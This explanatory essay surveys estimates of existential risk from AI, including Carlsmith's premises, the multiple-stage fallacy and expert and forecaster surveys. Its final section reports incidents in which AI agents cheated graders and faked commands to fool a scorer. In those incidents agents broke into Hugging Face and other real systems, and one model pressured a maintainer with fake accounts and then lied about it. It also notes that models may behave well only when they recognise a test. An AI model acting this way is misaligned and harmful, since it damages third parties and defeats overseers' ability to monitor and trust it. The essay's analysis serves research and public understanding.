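The best-known calculation of this kind is in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He examined a single route, in which people lose control of AI systems that seek power. He estimated the risk up to 2070 because he and many of his readers could expect to live until then. He considered systems that can outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or political strategy, and that make plans and understand how power would affect those plans.

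| Premise (each assumes the ones above it) | Probability | All premises so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some of them seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
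| 5. They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The two 40% values lower the total most. Carlsmith expected it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power in unintended ways, but he thought ordinary testing would reveal many of the problems before anyone used the system. The fifth premise requires the harm to grow from a trillion dollars, about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, to humanity losing control for good, a much larger harm. He would add a percentage point or two for cases that skip a premise, such as someone building these systems out of pure curiosity. The total excludes harm from people who misuse AI that obeys them.

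Small changes in the steps' probabilities compound. Raising each of the first five by a fifth (from 65% to 78%, for example) lifts the result from 5.1% to 12.8%, and lowering each by a fifth cuts it to 1.7%. When Carlsmith tried his own low and high values, his results ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Even his central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, partly "depending on my mood".

In May 2022 he added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10%. The note does not explain the change or give new values for the six premises. Small changes to those values would be enough, since raising each of the first five by a seventh brings the estimate to 10%. His later essay, *Predictable updating about AI risk*, argues that someone who can foresee becoming more worried has reason to be more worried already.

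A reader today could reach almost as high an estimate by updating only the first two premises. AI systems have proved famous theorems, and companies now build them to carry out long tasks on their own, so 65% and 80% look low. Setting both to 100% gives 9.9%, without changing the estimates about alignment. But the later values should probably change too. If such systems arrive decades before 2070, people will have less time to learn how to make them safe, and the systems will have more time to cause a catastrophe by that date.

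Others have assigned their own probabilities to the same six steps. The safety researcher Rohin Shah did this for the Alignment Newsletter without looking at Carlsmith's values, and got 3%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares agreed that the risk was at least 5% but thought that figure much too low.

### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask instead how humanity might survive. They identify four ways and treat them as layers of protection, so catastrophe follows only if every layer fails. They find serious problems with all four.

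In a *technical plateau*, the science proves too hard and nobody ever builds an extremely powerful AI. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that we can rely on this, because AI may help to improve AI, and because millions of merely human-level systems in charge of the economy and weapons could be dangerous enough. A shortage of training data might slow progress for decades, but they are considering the next few thousand years.

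In a *cultural plateau*, humanity bans the research. A ban is hard to get because governments do not agree that the danger is real, everyone is tempted by the benefits, and nobody wants to stop alone. The authors think accidents are one of the likelier ways to get one, though air pollution kills about seven million people a year and the world has not banned what causes it. In their example, a safety tool stops an AI from destroying a city in 2030, so nobody feels the need for a ban, and in 2040 a stronger AI gets past the tool and destroys humanity. They conclude that preventing an accident can make a later catastrophe more likely, but not that people should let accidents happen.

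*Alignment*, in their sense, requires only that powerful AI has no reason to destroy us, not that it loves us. They still expect conflict over resources and control, and they point out that indifferent AI would not satisfy its makers. If a system flew off into space to study mathematics, its developers would build a more useful one.

The last route, *oversight*, means detecting and disabling dangerous systems. Cappelen and colleagues think it is unlikely to last, because every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or an off switch, and small risks accumulate. For example, a risk of 0.01% a year adds up to 26% over 3,000 years.

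If *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are the chances that each route works once the earlier ones have failed, then

P(doom) = (1 − *a*) × (1 − *b*) × (1 − *c*) × (1 − *d*).

If each route has a 50% chance, the risk is 6.25%. The risk is about 66% at 10% each and 0.01% at 90% each. Cappelen and colleagues reject the 90% values as overconfident and conclude that the risk is significant, say at least 5%. As a check, they note that if the chance of a plateau is at most 80%, powerful AI has at least a 20% chance of arriving. Keeping the total risk below 5% then requires at least a 75% chance that alignment or oversight works.

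(The paper contains two slips. Giving each route between 5% and 25% produces a P(doom) of 32% to 81%, not 24% to 81%; the lower figure would need a fifth layer. The authors also write that their optimist thinks survival 6,561 times likelier than their pessimist does. That is the ratio between the two chances of *destruction*. The chances of survival, 99.99% and 34%, differ by a factor of about three.)

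The 5% here and the 5% in Carlsmith's original calculation measure different risks. His deadline was 2070, while the one here is thousands of years away. His estimate also counts a world in which AI permanently held all political power, which the estimate here excludes as long as people kept a good deal of freedom in their own lives.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump at most a 50% chance at each, which comes to about 2% overall. By late March, according to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's method would then have put his chance of winning the nomination at 25%, but prediction markets put it at 75%.

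Yudkowsky calls this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. His main explanation, which Kaufman quoted in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), is that Silver probably failed to imagine how he would see Trump after watching him win the early stages. People also dislike giving probabilities close to 100%, so a long enough list of steps can make almost anything look improbable. Some steps on the list may also be unnecessary. Workshop participants discussing *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, which builds on Carlsmith's premises, found that the requirement of a trillion dollars of damage fitted some takeovers badly, because an AI could gain power lawfully or in a quiet coup without doing much visible damage first.

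*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects to Carlsmith's framing, which asks what must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen. One could instead ask what must go right for catastrophe to be extremely unlikely, and then each doubtful step would raise the estimated risk instead of lowering it.

Carlsmith knew of these problems. He recalculated with three premises instead of six, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%, though he admitted that he was by then used to thinking in terms of six. In a discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he added that refusing to break a claim into steps can hide how many things must be true for it to hold. This is a good reply, because the multiplication rule is correct and a single gut estimate of 30% can conceal just as many mistakes.

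Lists of ways to survive can mislead in the same way. A person who answers "50%" to every question would get a P(doom) of 25% from two layers of protection, 6.25% from four and 0.4% from eight, even with no new information about AI. Listing more ways to die has the opposite effect and raises the estimate, as the blogger TFD described in *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*. Suppose there are eight routes to catastrophe, no two of which can happen together, and each has a 5% chance. The total is 40%, but someone who slightly overestimates each route, at 10%, gets 80%.

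Sometimes the steps have little influence on the final estimate. *My P(doom) is 17.42%* describes how its author put probabilities on 11 claims and got about 37.5%. That seemed far too high to him, so he adjusted for biases and ended at 3.38%. A year later, his estimate was 17.42%. The adjustment for biases had divided his original estimate by about 11, a bigger change than most arguments about a single step could justify.

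Some evidence suggests that people can estimate the steps consistently. For the essay *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Alex Bates, a health economist who posts online as Froolow, surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk. The questions followed Carlsmith's steps but assumed that somebody builds AGI and set no deadline. The respondents' direct estimates of the total risk roughly matched the product of their estimates for each step, though they may have adjusted one to fit the other.

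### When each step is a range

Most people are unsure what probability to give each step. Suppose there are two steps, and the probability of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, for an average of 50%. If the two probabilities are independent, there are four equally likely scenarios, with risks of 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their average is 25%, the same as 50% × 50%, so the uncertainty doesn't change the average risk. But three of the four scenarios are fairly safe, and the fourth accounts for 81% of the total risk.

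The average does change if the steps are related. If alignment is hard, for instance, dangerous systems are more likely to reach the public and may also be harder to stop. Suppose it is equally likely that both steps have a 90% probability or that both have a 10% probability. The risk is then either 81% or 1%, and the average rises to 41%.

Bates drew an optimistic conclusion from the uneven spread. Multiplying the survey's central answers gave a risk of 18.7%. Bates then built 5,000 imaginary sets of answers by picking a random respondent's value for each step. The risk was below 3% in about half of the sets and 50% or more in about 5% of them. Bates's headline estimate was 1.6%, which Bates still considered too high for comfort.

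The 1.6% estimate is too low to guide a decision. It is the geometric mean of the odds, which is calculated from logarithms, so a few tiny estimates can lower it a lot. That may be a good way to combine the opinions of several forecasters, but the expected harm depends on the ordinary average, which was 9.65% across all 5,000 sets. The 5% of sets with a risk of at least 50% add at least 2.5 percentage points to that average, which is more than the whole 1.6% estimate. The 1.6% figure is also sensitive to extreme answers, since dropping the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question raised it to about 7%.

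Readers of the essay also objected to mixing different people's answers across the steps. Suppose one person gives all six steps 10% and another gives them all 99%. Their totals are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. Drawing each step's answer at random from either person lowers the average to 2.6%, because six high answers in a row become rare. In Bates's survey, keeping each person's answers together raised the average from 9.65% to about 17%. Bates accepted that this was the strongest objection, but replied that most of the answers were only weakly related. Some of that relation may also come from gloomy people giving high answers to everything, and mixing would remove that bias. But where one fact about AI does affect several steps, mixing loses information and makes the risk look smaller than it is.

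Bates argues more convincingly that the spread in estimates is a reason to find out how high the risk is. A drastic measure such as a one-year halt is worthwhile only if the risk is high enough, so knowing whether it is could save a lot of money or many lives. The place to look may be whether people could stop an AI that had begun to misbehave, since the 14 survey respondents who called themselves experts differed from the rest mainly on this question. They thought people would fail about three times in four, while the others put the odds at roughly even.

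## What surveys and forecasting tournaments have found

Bates asked 42 people for a probability at each step toward catastrophe. Other researchers have put simpler questions to much larger groups, usually asking only for the overall probability.

### AI researchers

The claim that AI researchers see a 5% chance of extinction comes from AI Impacts, a research organisation whose surveys are led by Katja Grace, who also wrote the objections to near-certain catastrophe. In autumn 2023 her team wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 took part. Each participant received one of three questions, chosen at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

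When 1,321 people were asked how likely future AI advances were to cause this, with no deadline, their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. A second group, asked the same question about the next 100 years, also gave a median of 5%. A third group, asked only about cases in which people cannot control the AI, gave a median of 10%. The narrower event got the higher median, which is the same inconsistency as in the 2022 survey.

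AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the team sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. The median answer to the general question had doubled to 10%.

Opinion changed much less between 2023 and 2024 than the rise in the median from 5% to 10% suggests. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. In 2023, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave an answer of at least 10%, depending on the wording of the question. In 2024, 51% did across all three wordings combined. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, when nearly half a group already says 10% or more, a few more such answers can raise the median from 5% to 10%.

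### Forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters took part. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. The median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The two groups differed more over AI than over any other danger, according to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. People who worried more about AI also tended to worry more about pandemics and nuclear war, which suggests that some of the disagreement has little to do with AI.

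The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys AI scientists, economists, superforecasters and members of the public about once a month in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the ninth wave, from May and June 2026, which used the 10%-of-humanity definition of a global catastrophe and asked about two scenarios. If progress is slow and AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, the median expert puts the chance that AI causes such a catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid and AI in 2030 can match or beat the best humans at mental and physical tasks, the median expert's estimates for the same dates are 1%, 5% and 10%.

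The institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase by 2030 is more than twelvefold. Even so, 5% by 2050 is only about 0.2% a year. Hubinger's 10% over ten years implies about 1% a year, five times as much, even though he was estimating the risk that everyone dies.

The panel thinks smaller disasters are likely. The median expert gives a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster says 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. If such an event happens by 2050, both expert groups give a 50% chance that it will come by 2035, which makes the experts' overall chance for 2035 about 31%. They most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error in critical infrastructure. If progress is rapid, experts also see about a 25% chance that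 two of the eight largest democracies will have become authoritarian by 2040, a danger that a death toll would not measure.

### Safety specialists and AI systems

In February 2026, before the Summit on Existential Security, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields gave a median probability of 25% (mean 34%) for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The question did not specify AI as the cause. One respondent put extinction below 10% and thought disempowerment considerably more likely, so the 25% median is a poor guide to how likely the group thought extinction alone was.

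*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, a study from November 2026, asked 241 models from 33 developers the general AI Impacts question. The median answer was 10%, and nine-tenths of the models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. That range is much narrower than the researchers', but the models learned from overlapping collections of human writing, so their 241 similar answers are much weaker evidence than 241 independent ones would be.

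Harford reports that the AI forecasters in Tetlock's newer project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, estimated an 8.5% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 and a less than 5% chance of one caused by AI.

| Who answered | Event | Deadline | Median probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | None | 5% |
| 655 AI researchers, 2023 | The same | 100 years | 5% |
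| 661 AI researchers, 2023 | The same, through inability to control AI | None | 10% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 (1,580 in the whole survey) | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | None | 10% |
| 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI | 2100 | Experts 3%, superforecasters 0.38% |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 1% / 5% / 10% |
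| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | The same | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.08% / 1% / 2% |
| 59 safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | 2100 | 25% |
| 241 language models, 2026 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | None | 10% |
| AI forecasters, 2026 | AI kills about 10% of people | 2030 / 2050 | Under 0.5% / under 5% (single forecasts) |

### Expecting a good result and reporting a serious risk

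In 2023 Grace and colleagues also asked people to suppose that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and to assign probabilities to long-run outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad. About 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Of that group, 48%, or about a third of all respondents, still gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

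An optimistic researcher might have answered 35% extremely good, 35% fairly good, 15% neutral, 5% fairly bad and 10% extremely bad. She thinks a good outcome is more than four times as likely as a bad one, but a headline could also count her among researchers who see a 10% chance of disaster. Similarly, 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome.

Other surveys show the same mixture of optimism and concern. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes a poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews. Nearly half (48.5%) expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, and about 64% found it at least somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would be a major risk to humanity within five years, so at least 12% held both views.

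In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 57.5% of the panel's experts and 69.8% of its superforecasters expect AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. The superforecasters are the most optimistic of the three groups about AI's overall effect, but they are also the most likely to expect a disaster that kills 50 people.

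The panel's tenth wave, reported in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, asked about the benefits of AI. The median expert expected American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 with rapid progress and 85 with slow progress. Experts also expected yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to fall to 500,000 by 2050 with rapid progress, compared with 1.65 million with slow progress. Most groups expected life satisfaction to stay almost flat in both scenarios.

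These forecasts allow a rough comparison of lives lost and saved. In them, rapid progress adds four percentage points to the chance of a global catastrophe by 2050. If a catastrophe killed 830 million people, the minimum to count as one, the added risk would amount to 33 million expected deaths. At the 2050 rate, the gain against the three diseases would take about 29 years to prevent that many deaths. The comparison leaves out everything else that better medicine might cure, which could easily account for most of the lives saved.

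Even researchers who agree about the risk can disagree about how fast AI should progress. In the December 2024 survey, 34% of researchers said faster global progress would make them most optimistic, 34% said slower, and 29% preferred the current pace. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) discusses a survey of former officials, retired officers and other national security specialists. Most of them put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate to keep pursuing global leadership in AI, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026).

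### Who answers

The choice of respondents can affect a survey's results more than the question does. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that organisers of a public event at Harvard asked the audience almost the same question that AI Impacts had asked researchers. The audience's average answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers. Slightly different wording and two years of AI progress may explain part of the gap, but people who choose to attend an event about extinction are not a random sample. The safety leaders were also self-selected, as most had chosen to work on these risks because they thought them large.

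Interviews are even more selective. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* covers videos in which the safety group Palisade Research interviewed 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. Palisade acknowledges that it found interviewees through its own contacts and that people with something to say were the most likely to accept.

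Critics suspect a milder form of this bias in the AI Impacts surveys. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that he declined to answer the 2023 questions after reading them because they took the perspective of people worried about extinction. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face ignored her invitation, as she ignores most requests for work from strangers. She also objected that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Others pointed to funding from groups linked to effective altruism, a movement that has made AI risk a priority.

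Only 15% of the people invited in 2023 took part, so the results could in principle be far off. If 45% of those who replied put the risk at 10% or more, but only 20% of those who did not reply would have given such an estimate, the true share among everyone invited would be about 24%.

Grace's *FAQ* gives good reasons to doubt that the bias is this large. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 95% of people who answered one question reached the end, so few can have quit because of the questions on extinction. Her most useful evidence is that the median was also 5% among people who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. This makes it unlikely that people already very worried about AI produced the result, though these respondents may differ from people who ignored the invitation.

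The 2024 sample probably underrepresents the people closest to the most capable systems, because AI Impacts finds respondents through published papers and the leading AI companies now publish less.

Dropouts may have affected the results of the 2022 tournament. A reader of the institute's announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters left before the end. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The reader suspected that experts willing to spend months debating the end of the world were unusually open to strange ideas, and so gave higher estimates of the risk.

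### Wording, anchors and missing feedback

Small changes in a question can move answers by decades. In 2023, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked about every *occupation*, they gave the same chance by 2116, although an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks. The gap was still 56 years in the 2024 survey. Respondents also gave later dates when asked how likely the change was by a given year than when asked for the year it would reach a given probability.

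The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the expert panel, misread one of its own questions. In the first wave, the average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute reported as the chance of rapid progress. The experts had been predicting what share of the panel would later choose that scenario as the best match. An expert who was certain of moderate progress might still expect 23% of her colleagues to choose the rapid scenario. The institute corrected *Introducing LEAP* after complaints, and titotal published an explanation of the error.

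When a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worries them, only 3% named existential risk as their main worry, according to Portfolio. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes their concerns as more immediate and social than talk of extinction suggests. The 3% figure does not contradict a median estimate of 10%, because a researcher can give extinction that probability and still worry more about fake videos, which she sees every week.

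The most troubling result is that a question's numbers or format can strongly affect the answer, an effect called anchoring. In a survey linked to the 2022 tournament, college graduates gave estimates of AI extinction risk nearly a million times lower when they first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". If percentages lead people to choose whole numbers between 1 and 99, some of the 5% answers may mean only "possible but very unlikely".

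Grace replies that someone who believed the risk was one in a million would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%. She adds that AI researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or slightly higher numbers. The effect is probably weaker among experts and superforecasters than among the public, but a member of the institute's staff who thought so admitted that its size had surprised the team. Until someone repeats the experiment on experts, the effect remains a serious reason to distrust the exact figures.

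Questions about extinction also reward the wrong answer. A commenter quoted in *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* complained that forecasters on the website Metaculus had no incentive to do well on them, and that some joked about betting low because nobody would collect a score after the end of the world. The joke is mathematically sound. Suppose a forecaster believes the risk is *p* but reports *q*, and her penalty is the squared gap between her report and what happens. Since only survivors are ever scored, her expected penalty is

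(1 − *p*) × *q*²

which is smallest when *q* = 0, whatever she believes.

The tournament's organisers tried to get around this by also paying people for predicting other participants' answers. Those who predicted these answers most accurately gave lower estimates of every risk. This is weak evidence for the lower estimates, because it measures how well people know others' opinions rather than the danger itself.

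### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

Few people changed their minds during the 2022 tournament, even though they could earn money by persuading others. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 11 sceptics and 11 "concerned" participants. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The concerned participants were experts recommended by people in the effective altruism community and at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

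Over eight weeks, the sceptics and the concerned participants read, wrote and argued by video call. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments.

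The concerned group and the sceptics could each summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding was not the main reason they disagreed. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would beat humans at over 95% of economically relevant mental work. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI would develop deadly goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

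The participants then looked for events before 2030 that ought to change their minds. Near-term economic effects and most advances in AI's abilities mattered little. One of the best candidates was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down, but they expected the answer to close only about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between the two groups. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and wanted to see dangerous abilities demonstrated, while the concerned group cared more about progress in alignment.

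The two sides were much closer on a wider question. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. The figures for 2100 alone therefore greatly understate how concerned the sceptics are about AI.

One reader argued that a long argument is probably not good enough if it cannot persuade smart people with good forecasting records. This is a fair point against the concerned group's confidence, but the sceptics barely persuaded that group either. The sceptics also started from an assumption of their own, that the world usually changes slowly.

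### Whose record is better

Recent AI progress has cast doubt on that assumption. In 2023 the AI Impacts respondents expected that AI would take 27 years to be able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar prize each. Anthropic's models proved one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, three years later, in November 2026, as Aaronson reported. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance of AI solving or substantially helping to solve one by 2040. A success 14 years before that deadline doesn't prove the 60% forecast wrong, but it suggests that the experts expected it too late.

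One of the panel's short-range forecasts also looked too low almost at once. In April 2026 the panel began predicting the length of software tasks that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long a human expert would need. The starting point was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model, which meant that more than four-fifths of the rise expected for the year had happened in under three weeks.

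According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the superforecasters had expected 3.5 hours by the end of the year, almost the same as the experts. The public had expected 3 hours, which the Anthropic model had already passed. The groups differed more on when AI would complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

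These forecasts give no reason to trust experts over superforecasters on the speed of AI progress. Even if experts were clearly better at predicting speed, that would not settle whom to trust on the danger, because the same knowledge may not help them predict how much harm AI will do. The other evidence is slight and mixed. In the 2022 tournament, the participants who best predicted other people's views gave low estimates of the risk. But another reader noted that Metaculus and a forecasting team called Samotsvety, which have done especially well in open competitions, put the risk from AI higher than the average superforecaster does.

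The panel's two scenarios show how much the speed could matter. If *w* is the chance of rapid progress, and slow progress is the only alternative, the experts' figures give a risk of global catastrophe by 2100 of roughly

*w* × 10% + (1 − *w*) × 2%.

Someone who raised *w* from 25% to 75% after seeing the past year's progress would raise the risk from 4% to 8%. Moving from certainty of slow progress to certainty of rapid progress would multiply the risk by five. In 2023 the concerned group's estimate was more than 160 times the sceptics', so a better forecast of how fast AI will progress would leave most of their disagreement unresolved.

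## What the behaviour of current AI systems shows about the risk

The sceptics in the 2023 project had asked for demonstrations rather than theory. In the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that, during tests of the models' hacking skills, their models had broken into real computer systems that nobody had told them to attack. The break-ins could be early signs of the behaviour that would lead to a catastrophe, or engineering failures that developers know how to correct.

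### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, copies of a model that work through a task on their own. Each was supposed to stay in an isolated computing environment and use one particular flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and agents stuck on those tasks caused most of what followed.

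Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, went to OpenAI's offices to investigate the behaviour of AI agents. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

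The agents had already found a way to produce the hidden text by cheating. They expected the automatic scorer to check their method as well, so they looked for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer never checked the method, and the attack did not improve their scores.

So far this looks more like extreme cheating than a bid for power. But some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, and about 7% of the records contained faked commands, where an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. The fakes Wijk and colleagues found were small trials. The agents were trying to fool the scorer, but human investigators read the same records. The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the material, although it was one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

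Some agents refused to join, and one wrote that the break-in was "clearly unethical". Of the 533 agents using the message board while the attack was spreading, more than 90% took part.

### What Anthropic found in its own records

Nine days after OpenAI disclosed its role, Anthropic reported three break-ins of its own in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It later found a fourth, and found nothing else as severe in a search of roughly 481 million records. All four happened during hacking exercises in which Claude had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. In the worst of the four, Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to approved organisations, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of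 them to enter a security company's database.

Anthropic first mostly blamed the faulty set-up, because Claude kept describing the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning. In September, it concluded that this reasoning was biased. When researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, without the history of the task, the copies were much more likely to treat the evidence as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had also written several times that its next step would work whether or not the environment was real.

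Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, made a simpler mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission because the company's name almost matched that of the fictional company in the exercise. In replays, it acted against the real company about 69% of the time. Proof that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice forbidding access cut the rate to about 23%, and a direct instruction cut it to zero. Clearer instructions might have prevented that attack, but Mythos 5 was harder to stop.

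Axios reported that Meta's models had also hacked real systems during testing. The Indian Express article *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* lists Google and the Chinese company Moonshot among those that have disclosed rogue or unwanted behaviour by their agents.

### Replaying an attack

The most informative experiment followed a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute deliberately ran its tests with open internet access and some safety filters off, to learn what the models could do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software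 project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Semafor's *Anthropic, OpenAI models attempt to fool humans* reported that the model then lied, calling the code an innocent mistake. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) concluded that the attack caused no real-world harm.

Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a character in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether that was why it attacked by replaying the incident with simulated responses in place of the internet (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). On a long task, a model works from a summary of its earlier work. The researchers stopped the replay just before the attack and edited this summary in up to 16 places to indicate that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the model was on the real internet.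 They then let the model continue. Separately, they asked it whether going ahead would hurt anyone.

After about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and outside the exercise, but even after all 16 edits it attacked in every run. Adding a section that told it not to attack cut the attacks to 3 of 25 runs. Mistaking a person for a character therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues think the model engaged in "motivated reasoning", reaching whatever conclusion allowed it to finish the task. They admit that their evidence for the cause is indirect, because they lack information about how Anthropic trained the model.

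Five of the six other models in this experiment also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. But the models' attack rates differed. When Anthropic replayed the same incident from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time and three other models did so between 0% and 13% of the time, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

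UK AISI and Anthropic then each tested several models in new, fully simulated hacking exercises. The table shows four Claude models, oldest first.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider (Järviniemi and colleagues) | Main reason for holding back (same test) | Took any severely harmful action (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles | 39% |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles | 82% |
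| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful | 33% |

Both tests show a large improvement after Mythos 5, but the rate for Mythos 5.1 is about a hundred times higher in Anthropic's test than in the other. Anthropic counted more kinds of harm, such as faking an identity, and its automated tester tried to provoke them. Neither column is a good estimate of how often a model would do such things in ordinary use.

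### Evidence that developers can reduce misalignment

Newer Claude models may do better in UK AISI's exercises because they behave better, or because they are better at recognising a test. They raised the possibility that they were in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. A model that behaved well only until it could gain far more by misbehaving would also do well on these exercises.

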